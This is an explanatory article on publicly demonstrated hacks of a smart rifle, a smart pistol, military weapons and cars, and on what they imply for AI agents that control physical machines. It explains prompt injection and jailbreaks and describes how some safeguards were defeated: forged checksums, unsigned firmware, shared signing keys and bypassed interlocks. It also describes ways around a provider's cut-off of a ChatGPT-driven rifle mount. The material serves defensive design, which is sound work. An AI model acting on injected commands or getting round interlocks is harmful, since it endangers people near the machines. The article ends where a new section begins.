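# Hacked networked weapons, vehicles and medical devices: lessons for AI agents that control physical machines

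## How a networked machine turns a command into motion

A networked machine takes commands over a radio or internet connection and has at least one actuator, a part such as a brake, motor, pump or firing mechanism that turns a signal into a physical effect. Examples include cars, insulin pumps, door locks and warehouse robots. Since 2008, researchers have publicly shown that they could take control of such machines, including pacemakers, cars, a self-aiming rifle and, more recently, walking robots.

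The designers of most of those machines assumed that a person would give the commands. Increasingly, the commands come from an AI agent, a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent that can send commands all the way to an actuator has physical tool access. The older attacks are relevant to such agents because an agent's commands follow much of the same route as a person's. An agent that unlocks a door relies on the same kinds of servers, radios and small computers as a person who unlocks it with a phone.

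### One command, from the phone to the door lock

When a car owner taps "unlock" in the carmaker's app, the command usually reaches the car through a cloud service rather than directly from the phone. *UniquID* (2019), a paper on identity checks for connected devices, describes the typical arrangement, in which the app contacts the service, and the service authenticates the user and forwards the command over the mobile network. Such a service is a back-end server, a manufacturer's or operator's computer that relays commands to many machines. The app cannot unlock the car without a signal, and a single fault in the server can expose every car that depends on it.

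Inside the car, the command first reaches a cellular unit called the T-Box. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) explains that the T-Box exchanges data with the server over 4G or 5G and passes messages to the car's electronic control units, the small computers that run its various subsystems. A typical connected car has hundreds of these units, which share an in-vehicle network, usually a type of wiring called a CAN bus. The unit that runs the door locks switches on a small motor, which moves the latch.

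Something can go wrong at each of these steps, so each needs its own check. The phone should confirm that its owner is holding it. The server has to verify who is sending a command, which is authentication, and decide whether that sender may do this particular thing, which is authorization. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a server might correctly verify that a request comes from Maria's account, then unlock whatever car the request names without checking that Maria is allowed to open it. Anyone with an account could then open anyone's car. Mistakes of this kind made up 36.4% of the 649 faults that Wang and colleagues confirmed, more than any other type.

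Encrypting the radio link keeps outsiders from reading a command, but a thief could still record a valid "unlock" signal and play it back without understanding it. The receiver therefore also needs to check that each signal is new. In the key-fob design of *A Secure Communication Protocol for Remote Keyless Entry System* (2025), the fob encrypts a random number together with the command, and the car verifies the number before carrying out the command. A replayed signal will fail as long as the car requires a different number each time.

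Then there is the car itself. It could simply trust whatever its server forwards, in which case whoever controls the server controls the car. The documentation for Tesla's *vehicle command* software describes a stricter arrangement. Tesla's servers forward a message only if the app presents a valid token, a digital pass that it gets from the user. The sender must also sign the command with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the car carries out the command only if the signature matches a public key on the car's own keychain. An intruder in Tesla's servers would still lack the private key. (Model S and X cars from before 2021 do not support the second step.)

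Local authorization is a machine's own check that a sender may give a particular command at that moment. A valid key shows who asked for a car's doors to open, but the car must also check that it is parked.

A classic CAN message carries no proof of which computer sent it, so without added protection the door unit, the control unit closest to the motor, will act on a well-formed message from anything on the same wiring. The unit can still check the state of the car. An interlock is a local mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever command arrives, for example by keeping the doors latched above walking pace. It doesn't depend on the sender's identity, so it still works after every earlier identity check has failed, unless the interlock is software that the attacker can replace.

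The route that carries remote commands to a machine also carries updates. A car's cloud platform, for example, typically delivers both. A machine or AI agent receives new software, models or add-ons through its update channel. The most sensitive of these is firmware, the software stored in a device that runs its hardware directly. Forged firmware can do more harm than a forged "unlock" command, which opens a door once, because it can change how the car evaluates every later command. The standard protection is code signing, a cryptographic mark that lets a device reject software its maker did not approve. Regulators address updates separately from cybersecurity, and the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, lists UN Regulation No. 155 for vehicle cybersecurity and No. 156 for software updates.

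### An AI agent in the user's place

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, released a standard for connecting AI models to physical equipment. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists manufacturing* (2026) described it as the company's first move into the field. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, each device gets a driver, software that operates the device through "read" commands (get the temperature) and "write" commands (set the temperature). The driver also produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can reach the driver through a command line, through code that it writes, or through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to tools. A tool server is a program that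 offers an agent a set of actions, such as moving a robot or opening a lock, as the buttons in the app do for the car owner.

The first users of the standard are mostly laboratories and manufacturers. Genentech, a biotechnology company, used it to coordinate a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader in a protein test. QuEra gave an agent control over parts of the laser system in its quantum computers, and Doosan Robotics is testing the standard on its arms. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the wider trend towards laboratories that run day and night. According to *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), robots in Amazon's warehouses unload, sort and fetch items on instructions in ordinary language. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists smart-home controls among the assistant's basic features.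 In the published work, robot dogs and drones controlled by general-purpose AI models are mostly test subjects.

Replacing the person with an agent changes the top of the path in two ways. The first change is to the commander's input. An app responds to taps on a fixed set of buttons, while an agent may take in web pages, emails, labels, camera images and speech. An AI model cannot reliably separate the material it should work on from the instructions it should follow. Prompt injection is text or speech in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the person typing is the attacker, from an indirect one, in which the attacker controls something the agent reads, such as a web page or a database. Researchers have also hidden instructions in images and sound. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that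 makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

Authentication at later steps does not stop indirect injection, because the agent holds a valid token and a valid key. When a planted sentence leads the agent to open a door, the server and the door both correctly confirm that the request comes from the authorized agent.

The other change is that nobody listed the actions in advance. While testing its standard, Anthropic watched Claude adjust a laser, look through a camera to see how the beam had moved, adjust it again, and finally write a script that aligned the laser in a single command with no further reasoning by the model. A laboratory would want this, but someone who had reviewed each "write" command separately would not have reviewed the sequence.

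A list of forbidden commands doesn't solve the problem either, because whether a command is dangerous often depends on the surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The paper describes robot control as a loop in which the model plans, a translation layer turns the plan into machine instructions, the hardware executes them, and sensors feed the result back into the next round of planning.

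Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) recounts an experiment in which two teams of four employees programmed robot dogs, one team with Claude's help. That team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed straight for the table until the organizer grabbed the machine and switched it off. No attacker was involved. A person had made an arithmetic error in a program that Claude had largely written. The command was valid and came from a legitimate sender, but the robot had no local check on distance.

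A person who approves each command can catch some of this, but this safeguard is getting weaker. When Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise in *Project Fetch*'s second phase, a newer Claude model did all the programming, while the researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands and the move to each new task. The model needed under ten minutes for four tasks that had taken the earlier teams about three hours and six hours, though it still could not get the robot to fetch the ball. A person approving work at that pace has little time to think about each step. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a study of AI models flying a drone, predicts "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost" once models are reliable enough. Mistakes with physical machines can also be permanent. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but as the Shanghai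 AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a spilled chemical or a contaminated sample may be impossible to restore.

Current AI models are too slow to run most motors directly, which helps defenders. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Claude plays robotics* that real-time control of a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models manage less than one. Even when the simulator was paused between commands, the models mostly failed at controlling the joints directly. They did far better when they gave high-level directions, such as a walking speed, to a separate controller trained to move the legs. So a faster, simpler program usually sits between the AI model and the motor, and that program can refuse a command without interpreting any text.

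According to Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, devices under Anthropic's standard declare their limits, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents operate within them by default. A proposal published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, *draft-sunyi-hacp-protocol-00*, gives a local program sole control of the hardware and has it enforce the security policy. How much these safeguards can achieve depends partly on whether AI-driven machines are insecure chiefly because of the model or because of the system around it, which is still disputed.

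### Three failure patterns and five questions

Three patterns of failure are useful for comparing the older cases with the newer ones. The examples here are invented.

- Remote override: a command from outside the machine displaces the person or program meant to be in charge of it. A delivery robot is following its route when a stranger's message turns it into traffic.
- Update-channel compromise: an attacker gets tampered software, a tampered model or a tampered add-on into the path by which the machine or agent receives new ones. A lock maker's server sends out an altered update, and ten thousand locks install it overnight.
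- Weak local authorization: the machine carries out a command without checking for itself that this sender may give it now. An infusion pump doubles a dose because a correctly formatted message arrived from a hospital printer.

These are not exclusive categories. Remote override describes an outcome, update-channel compromise describes a way in, and weak local authorization describes a missing check, so one attack can easily involve all of them, as the 2015 demonstration on a Jeep did. Sorting each case into a single box would therefore lose information. Five questions keep more of it:

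1. How did the attacker reach the machine? An attack that requires touching the device threatens one owner at a time. One that works over the internet may threaten every unit sold.
2. Which check was missing? The answer is a place on the path from app to actuator, and often more than one.
3. What could the actuator then do? Control of a car's radio and control of its brakes may begin with the same fault.
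4. Which local limit still held? A mechanical safety catch or a fixed maximum dose can turn a complete takeover of the software into a nuisance. This is easy to leave out of a dramatic story, and it is the best guide to what is worth building.
5. How did the maker repair the fault? A company can correct its own server in a day. Firmware may need a workshop visit, and some devices never get a fix.

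Several kinds of evidence help answer these questions. A published demonstration proves that an attack worked on a particular machine, but not how often anyone attempts it. A vulnerability count covers many machines, but it depends on where people looked as well as where the faults are. For instance, most of the 649 faults in Wang and colleagues' collection came from competitions on 48 cars. Contestants had to repeat each attack on a second car to which they had no legitimate access, so these were at least working attacks. A controlled experiment can show what causes a failure, within the limits of its set-up. In Anthropic's drone study, the best model matched or beat the reference solution on four of five simulated sub-tasks, but it flew the real drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. A theoretical argument can cover every system that meets its assumptions, including systems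 nobody has built yet, but someone has to examine a given pump or robot to find out whether it meets them.

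## Demonstrated attacks on firearms and audits of military weapons

Most guns have no computer or radio, so there are few publicly known attacks on firearms. The best documented one targeted a hunting rifle.

### The TrackingPoint rifle

TrackingPoint sold ordinary bolt-action rifles with a small computer in the scope for about $13,000. The shooter pressed a button to mark a target and then held the trigger, and the rifle fired only once the barrel lined up with the mark. The computer allowed for wind, temperature and the weight of the bullet.

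Security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger saw the rifle at a gun show in Virginia and decided to buy and hack one. They worked on two rifles for a year, according to the Wired report quoted in *Hacking a Sniper Rifle* (Wittes, 2015), and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2015. Sandvik gave a longer account in a January 2016 talk, *10 Things I Learned From Hacking A Linux-Powered Rifle*, archived by the German technical library TIB. She had never handled guns before, but with the scope's help she did not miss a shot.

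Sandvik and Auger found only minor faults in the first four or five months. *When IoT Attacks*, their conference slides, gives TrackingPoint credit for this, because the company had disabled the USB ports during start-up, put a password on the maintenance console, and encrypted and signed its software updates. The couple got further only after taking a scope apart, which damaged it.

They gained remote access through the rifle's own Wi-Fi network, which let a companion watch the view through the scope on a phone or enter the wind speed. The network was off by default. Its password was easy to guess, and the owner couldn't change it. Once a phone was connected, the rifle didn't check who was sending commands, so a stranger could send the same ones as the owner. TrackingPoint had also left in administrative commands that its apps didn't offer, and anyone on the network who knew them could use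 them.

The fault that carries over most directly to other machines is that the program calculating the shot did not check its input. The app accepted only sensible values for things like temperature. Sandvik told Threatpost that the back end had no such checks, although the couple's slides list back-end validation among the things TrackingPoint got right. She explained in a later talk that the software that answered the app did check its input, but the deeper program that calculated the shot accepted whatever reached it. The researchers bypassed the first program and gave the second an absurd figure for the ammunition, which the scope used to calculate the shot. In the demonstration for Wired, the bullet hit a bullseye 2.5 feet (about 75 centimetres) from the intended one, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Hack Linux-Powered, Self-Aiming Smart Rifle, Causing It To Change Targets*.

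They could also lock the trigger, shut the owner out of the scope or erase the scope's files. If the scope stopped working, the rifle could still fire, but it was heavy and hard to aim.

The shooter would have noticed very little. A small number in the corner of the display showed how many devices were connected, but Sandvik doubted that anyone concentrating on a target would see it change, and an attacker with full control could alter it. The view jumped when the false value took effect, but according to Bitdefender, Sandvik said a shooter might think they had bumped the rifle.

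The updates had a different weakness. The rifle fetched them through the owner's phone over an unencrypted connection. TrackingPoint signed the packages, which reduced the risk, but a signature protects a device only if the maker alone can produce it. The rifle accepted updates signed with any key on its trusted list, and one key that could sign them was stored on every rifle the company had sold. Anyone who extracted that key from one rifle could sign software that all the others would accept. As with Tesla's cars, checking a signature required only a public key, so the signing key did not need to be on the rifle. Sandvik used the flaw to take full control of her own rifle. The risk to other people's rifles is inferred from the shared key, not from a test on them, and an attacker would still have had to come within Wi-Fi range of each one once.

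The couple tried for six months to contact TrackingPoint and got no reply. The company was in financial difficulty by then and had announced in May that it would take no more orders, according to OutdoorHub's *How Two Hackers Took Control of a TrackingPoint Rifle Through Wi-Fi* (2015). After a Wired reporter called, the company promised to mail its roughly 1,000 customers a patch on a USB drive. In January 2016 Sandvik said that it had never done so. The only change she knew of was a notice on the company's website telling owners that they could keep using the Wi-Fi if they were confident that no hackers were within 100 feet.

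However, Sandvik and Auger could not make the rifle fire by hacking it. A person had to pull the trigger, and the electronics acted on the trigger only through a lock, which could hold back a shot but not start one. TrackingPoint's founder, John McHale, relied on this limit when he told reporters that "the fundamentals of shooting don't change even if the gun is hacked". Smithsonian Magazine's *Hackers Have Figured Out How to Control Smart Rifles* also reports his view that the shooter is ultimately responsible for a gun's safety.

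The person at the trigger decides whether to fire, but the scope calculates the aim, so a shot that person approves can go somewhere other than the intended target. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands has a similar problem whenever those commands are based on false settings or sensor readings.

Popular Science's *Smart Rifle's Software Can Be Hacked To Shoot Off-Target* doubted that the attack mattered much in practice, since anyone close enough to use the rifle's Wi-Fi could attack the shooter by simpler means. That objection seems fair for interference during a shot. It is weaker for a permanent change to the software, which an attacker could make in one visit and which would do its damage later, perhaps somewhere else.

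### The Armatix pistol

The TrackingPoint rifle's electronics helped with aiming, but those in the Armatix iP1, a pistol sold as a "smart gun", controlled whether the gun could fire at all. The iP1 was supposed to work only when it was close to a radio watch on its owner's wrist, so that a thief or a child could not use it.

At the DEF CON hacking conference in July 2017, a researcher known as Plore showed that he could get past this check and fire the pistol without authorization. He could also keep it from firing when it should, as IBTimes UK and all4shooters (2017) describe. AmmoLand's *Canada* (2017) reports that he defeated the check in three ways with less than $50 in parts, on a gun and watch that cost about $2,000 together.

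Designers of a lock normally have to choose whether it fails open or closed. If a gun's lock fails open, a thief can fire the gun, and if it fails closed, the owner is left defenceless. Someone other than the owner could force the iP1 into either state, so that choice gave no protection. The gun lacked reliable local authorization because it acted on signs that its owner was present, and another person could imitate or suppress the effect of those signs.

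Armatix's managing director, Helmut Brandtner, did not dispute the result. In early August the company knew of the problem but had not announced a recall. Each attack required someone to be holding the gun or close to it.

### Audits of military weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied far more expensive weapons. For *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), its auditors read the reports of military test teams that had tried to break into selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers and officials from nine weapon programs. The auditors did not attack any systems themselves.

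Nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise the weapon's mission. The testers seldom needed advanced tools. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. But a Defense Department test official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined adversary could spend months trying to break in. Several systems still used the default passwords of their commercial software.

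Like the rifle's shooter, operators often did not know that anything was wrong. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because the system often crashed for no known reason. On a third system, the intrusion alarm worked correctly but was always red, so people had stopped looking at it.

Repairs were also slow. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones again to take control. Its officials blamed a contractor error. Officials from another program gave a better reason for delay. They said they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing one can take months, since a bad update to an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Some deployed weapons can also receive new software only when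 they return to particular sites.

Some program officials thought the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organizations and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. GAO agreed with the testers and concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total.

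The tests also generally left out industrial control systems, which on a ship may run the engines and fire suppression. This gap is important for understanding physical effects because those computers are the closest to the actuators.

The public version of the audit omits the names of the weapons, program offices and test reports, and the details of the vulnerabilities. GAO planned to give Congress a classified briefing. Its definition of a weapon system includes radios and satellites as well as aircraft and combat vehicles, so a reader can't tell whether "full control" in a given case meant control of a gun or of a radio. Some programs may also have fixed their faults before the weapon entered service. The audit is therefore good evidence that testers could get into almost every system they tested, but much weaker evidence about what they could have made those systems do.

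GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the programs it selected had carried out or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier programs had. But three of the five programs it examined had awarded contracts without cybersecurity requirements, and contractors have to deliver only what their contracts specify. In 2022 the Army published guidance on putting these requirements in contracts. In May 2026 Navy officials told GAO that they expected to finish their guidance, which will also cover the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal year 2028.

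According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the managers of the B-52 bomber's engine and radar upgrades still plan to run key cybersecurity tests only after production has started, when problems are harder to fix.

The office that oversees operational testing has lost staff, and another GAO report found that cuts since May 2025 limit how deeply it can examine weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office has 173 programs on its oversight list, according to Legis1. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that GAO described a risk and did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem. But fewer or shallower tests would also leave less for a future audit to find, and a shorter list of known vulnerabilities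 could be mistaken for progress.

### A rifle mount that took spoken orders

In January 2025, a video spread online of a motorized rifle mount that followed commands given in ordinary speech. Its developer, an engineer known as STS 3D, described an imaginary attack to ChatGPT, and the rifle turned and fired at nearby walls. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the system interpreted the commands with OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets programs hold spoken conversations with the company's models.

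In this case, the person in charge of the rifle gave the commands, so authentication would have changed nothing. But the developer had removed the need for a person to pull the trigger for each shot, a limit that still applied to the TrackingPoint rifle.

OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" a violation of its policies and had told the developer to stop, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*. OpenAI also revoked the developer's access to the service. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* notes that the company has military contracts of its own.

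A cut-off like this stops further requests from one account to one company's models. It can be very useful because it takes effect quickly, doesn't require anyone to find the machine, and leaves a device that depends entirely on the hosted model unable to process commands.

The cut-off left the motors, the mount and any software on the developer's own computer in place. Futurism pointed out that nobody outside the project knew how the developer had integrated OpenAI's service. If the model only turned speech into a few simple directions and conventional software did the aiming, the cut-off removed little more than voice control, which a keyboard could replace.

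The developer could also switch to a downloaded model, to which no provider can revoke access. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, described running capable Chinese models on his laptop in July 2025, and OpenAI released downloadable models a few days later.

A provider also has to discover such a project before it can act. This developer's project appeared in a viral video, but with a more discreet developer the provider would see only the requests, and instructions to turn a rifle mount to the left may look just like instructions to turn a camera. Even in this case, the rifle had already fired by the time OpenAI intervened. An interlock on the mount could have blocked the shot whichever model sent the command, but the developer would have had to install it.

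Provider rules matter even less for weapons that companies build for armed forces. Futurism mentions the Bullfrog, a robotic turret from the defence contractor Allen Control Systems that can fire a machine gun. Whether such a turret has good local checks depends largely on what the buyer demands, and as noted earlier, some contracts include no cybersecurity requirements.

### What so few cases can support

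Sandvik chose a rifle partly because it would get attention. In the talk that TIB recorded, she said a hacked toaster would not have had the same effect. This is a good reason to pick a target, but it means that we can't tell from the published cases how often guns are vulnerable. McHale thought malicious use of the rifle's flaws very unlikely, and eWeek's *Black Hat Researchers Hack Rifle for Fun* (2015) reports that Auger also saw little chance of it. Flaws found later in the Vision 60, a walking robot made by Ghost Robotics, provide more evidence about machines with military uses, but not about firearms.

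However, a single case is enough to refute a general claim. These attacks show that a range check in an app does not always protect the calculation behind it, and that the safety of signed updates depends on where the signing key is kept. The evidence that the trigger is a safeguard is weaker, since it comes from one manufacturer's design and two researchers who spent a year on it. The safeguard worked because firing required a mechanical part that the software did not control, and a hobbyist later built a gun without such a part.

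## Demonstrated attacks on cars

Software in a modern car can control the brakes, steering, engine and locks, and a carmaker may sell hundreds of thousands of cars with the same flaw. Researchers have published attacks on cars since 2010. The earliest went through the wiring under the dashboard, while some of the most recent went through websites that carmakers built for their staff and dealers.

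### A cable, then a phone call

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego connected a computer to the in-vehicle network of an ordinary car. They could stop the engine, falsify the speedometer reading, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Messages on the network carried no proof of who sent them, so the car's control units acted on the researchers' commands as they would on each other's.

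Critics pointed out that an attacker who is already in the car could just as well cut the brake lines. In the group's 2011 follow-up, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues called this criticism "significant, and justifiable" and investigated whether an outsider could gain the same control without touching the car.

The researchers attacked a mid-priced sedan, one of 100,000 to 200,000 that the maker had built in a year, and found several ways in. The CD player had a forgotten update function that installed new firmware from a disc unless the user pressed the right button. Mechanics serviced the car with a plug-in device that accepted commands from anyone on the workshop's Wi-Fi, so one infected device could alter every car that came in and infect other devices. The car's Bluetooth unit would pair with a stranger's phone without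 approval from anyone in the car.

The car also had a built-in mobile phone, which called for help after a crash and accepted incoming calls. Callers had to prove that they were the manufacturer's call centre, but the check sometimes accepted a wrong answer, so anyone who rang often enough would pass. In one test the researchers dialled the car from an office phone, played a recording into the handset from an iPod, and took control of it.

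Any of these routes could lead to control of the whole car. The sedan had several CAN buses, and a few of its units were connected to more than one bus and passed messages between them. Those units accepted new firmware over the bus, so an attacker who controlled the CD player could also take control of the brakes. People in the industry told the researchers that carmakers usually separated the buses for bandwidth and ease of integration, not for security as the researchers had once supposed.

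Checkoway and colleagues also tested what a criminal could do with this access. They made the car unlock its doors, start its engine and release its gear lever, so that an accomplice with no technical skill could drive it away. In the test, the accomplice only drove it forwards and backwards, because the steering column had a mechanical lock that no computer controlled and the team didn't want to break it. The team also recorded conversations in the cabin, tracked the car's position, and used a single command to make two cars more than 1,000 miles apart sound a harmless chime. They predicted that a thief with such access would sort through thousands of cars by value and location instead of picking out individual ones.

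Nearly all the flaws lay where one company's code met another's. For example, the modem supplier's software allowed much longer messages than the receiving code expected. Carmakers bought control units as finished parts, often without ever seeing the source code, so they had trouble checking how the parts worked together. An AI agent may have the same kind of boundaries between companies' code if it reaches a machine through a model from one company, a tool server from another and a driver from a third.

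### The Jeep Cherokee

In 2013 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over the brakes and steering of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape with a laptop cabled to each car. Toyota repeated the industry's old objection, replying that the industry's focus was on preventing attacks by wireless devices outside the vehicle, and said it believed its systems were secure. The 2011 study had already demonstrated such wireless attacks. But *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) points out that the study did not name the car or document in detail how the attacks worked. These omissions probably made the result easier to ignore.

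Miller told Scientific American, for *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, that the pair decided to show they could hack a car remotely "since the manufacturers blew us off". They compared the designs of many models and bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which was within their budget and was one of three that seemed to present the fewest obstacles to an attacker. Their results therefore show what was possible on a promising target, and are weaker evidence about the average car of the time.

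The Jeep's head unit, the dashboard computer that runs the radio and navigation, had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network and was wired to both of the car's CAN buses. One of its services accepted requests from outside the car, and the pair eventually found that it accepted them over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) recalls that he could reach cars anywhere in the United States from his living room, as long as they were on. The driver didn't have to click on anything or make a mistake.

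Control of the head unit let Miller and Valasek operate the radio, display and air conditioning and see the car's location, but not yet control the brakes. A separate chip inside the head unit handled traffic with the CAN buses, and it did not forward arbitrary messages. But the chip accepted new firmware without checking who had made it, so they installed a version that did forward them. If the chip had checked, Miller thinks they would probably have stopped there and published an attack that reached only the head unit.

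The control units on the buses then had no good way to recognize a false message. Many messages carried a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the message that lets the receiver detect accidental errors. But a checksum involves no secret, so anyone who knows the formula can compute it. Valasek and Miller worked out the formula from the firmware of the Jeep's parking unit, and after that their messages looked as valid as the real ones.

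The attacks Valasek and Miller could carry out depended heavily on the car's speed. The car's control units constantly exchange ordinary messages, for instance to operate the locks and turn signals. Diagnostic messages, which are meant for mechanics, are more powerful, and the pair could use them to stop the engine or disable the brakes. Most of the units ignored diagnostic messages once the car was going faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour. This was a useful interlock, but the pair noted that an attacker might get around it by forging the speed reading.

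A computer could turn the Jeep's steering wheel because the car could park itself and could steer back when it drifted out of its lane. In their 2011 paper, Checkoway and colleagues had listed steering among the last things in a car that computers generally did not control, so driver-assistance features had since given attackers a new actuator. Valasek and Miller used the parking feature, which was still hard to misuse because the real parking unit kept sending true messages while an attacker sent false ones. In a similar situation, the Prius had acted on whichever message it received more often, but the Jeep detected the conflict and switched the feature off. The researchers therefore had to silence the real parking unit first, and because that took a diagnostic message, it worked only at low speed.

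The Jeep's check is simple, and other machines could copy it. The steering unit could not identify which message was false, but it could detect that something was wrong and turn off an optional function. This is safe in a car because the driver can still steer. It would be less safe in a machine that nobody else is controlling, where the designer also has to decide what the machine should do after it stops accepting commands.

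The speed limit did not cover the Jeep's transmission, which Miller and Valasek disabled on a highway during a demonstration for Wired in July 2015. The driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it, according to the CERT Coordination Center's official notice about the flaw, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). The pair later turned the steering wheel 90 degrees at 60 miles per hour, according to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*. They had plugged a laptop into the car for those tests, so the result shows which commands the control units would accept at speed but does not reveal a new way to gain access to the car.

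### How Fiat Chrysler repaired the Jeep

Miller and Valasek first told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014. They reported the chip in March 2015 and the access over the mobile network in May. The company released a patch on July 16, Wired published its article on July 21, and the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles on July 24. Scientific American mentions reports that the company knew of a possible flaw as early as January 2014, according to its filings with regulators.

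The patch stopped the head unit from accepting incoming connections. Fiat Chrysler could not send it to the cars over the air, so owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. When a repair requires owners to act, some cars stay unpatched for a long time.

Sprint acted much faster, and owners did not have to do anything. It blocked the relevant traffic on its network on July 23, according to Fiat Chrysler, or July 24, according to the researchers. After that, an attacker could reach an unpatched Jeep only from close by. Like OpenAI's cut-off of the rifle mount, the block worked because commands to the machine passed through a third party, and neither measure changed the machine itself.

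The recall of 1.4 million vehicles covered every model that might have had the flaw, including pickup trucks and sports cars. Valasek and Miller put the number of vulnerable vehicles in the hundreds of thousands, which is probably closer to what they could have reached, although Miller used the larger figure in 2019. The record $105 million penalty that US regulators imposed on Fiat Chrysler in the same period was for mishandling 23 earlier recalls of other defects, although news reports linked it to this recall.

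Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no real-world case in which someone had unlawfully hacked one of its vehicles, but a company whose cars keep no record of attacks would not learn of many. Miller and Valasek attacked their Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, and the car never reported a problem to the manufacturer. Miller adds that the attack left almost no forensic evidence.

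### Tesla and signed firmware

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, took remote control of a Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes the attack. The researchers imitated the Wi-Fi network that Tesla offers at its service centres and charging stations, and attacked the dashboard screen's web browser, which was years out of date. They then used a flaw in the car's equally old operating system to take over the rest of the dashboard computer. According to a Wired article linked by Zeus News, Tesla said the driver would have had to join the fake network and visit a malicious page, while the researchers said the car could do both by itself.

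Tesla had put a gateway, a separate computer that let only certain commands through, between the dashboard computer and the CAN bus. But the gateway checked new firmware only for the right format and checksum, and the researchers could compute a valid checksum for their own firmware. The designers had again relied on a check for accidental errors to stop attackers.

Once they controlled the gateway, the researchers could operate the brakes of a moving car. At low speed, they could also put the stability-control unit into a workshop mode, which disabled power assistance and made the car harder to steer and stop.

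The researchers also overcame an interlock that kept the Tesla's trunk from opening at high speed, even when they sent the correct command directly. The interlock relied on a speed reading that passed through the gateway. When the researchers made the gateway block the reading, the trunk opened. An interlock is not really independent if it gets its information from a part the attacker controls, however close it is to the motor. A robot arm that stops when a camera detects a person nearby has the same weakness if the camera's signal first passes through the computer that runs the AI agent.

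Tesla sent out fixes over the air within ten days. It patched the browser and the operating system, but its chief technical officer, JB Straubel, told Wired that "the browser vulnerability is not the real issue". Straubel thought the worse problem was that anyone who got deep enough into the car could rewrite the firmware of the parts that drive it. Tesla therefore introduced code signing, which it had been working on for months, earlier than planned.

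The small control units in a Tesla lack the computing power to check signatures, so the gateway verifies the signature on the update program, and the update program verifies each unit's firmware before installing it. Tesla keeps the signing key to itself, unlike TrackingPoint, which left one on every rifle. But the small units still accept whatever the update program gives them, so their security depends on the gateway's check of that program.

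Keen Security Lab carried out another attack on Tesla's cars within a year. Its *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) reports that the team bypassed the code signing and again sent commands of its choice to the control units, using them to run a light show on a Model X. Tesla sent out patches in July 2017, and most of the cars in active use soon had them.

Code signing still makes attacks harder. Keen was an unusually capable team that already knew the car, and it had to find new flaws to repeat its result. Miller told Wired that the Jeep attack might still have been possible with code signing, but it would have been so much harder that he and Valasek "probably wouldn't have bothered trying".

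Attackers can misuse the ability to replace a car's software remotely, but it also let Tesla repair its cars in days, while Jeep owners needed a USB stick. A maker that removes remote updates to reduce the risk of attack also loses its quickest way to fix other problems.

Other carmakers were slow to adopt code signing. In Help Net Security's *Tesla introduces code signing to harden their cars’ security*, Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, explains that Tesla had more control over its suppliers and dealers than its competitors did. A carmaker that starts to require signatures affects every independent mechanic and parts maker that reprograms its cars. Checkoway and colleagues had found most of the flaws they reported where work was divided among companies in this way. In 2019 Miller complained that outsiders still could not find out which manufacturers signed their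 code.

### From the car to the carmaker's server

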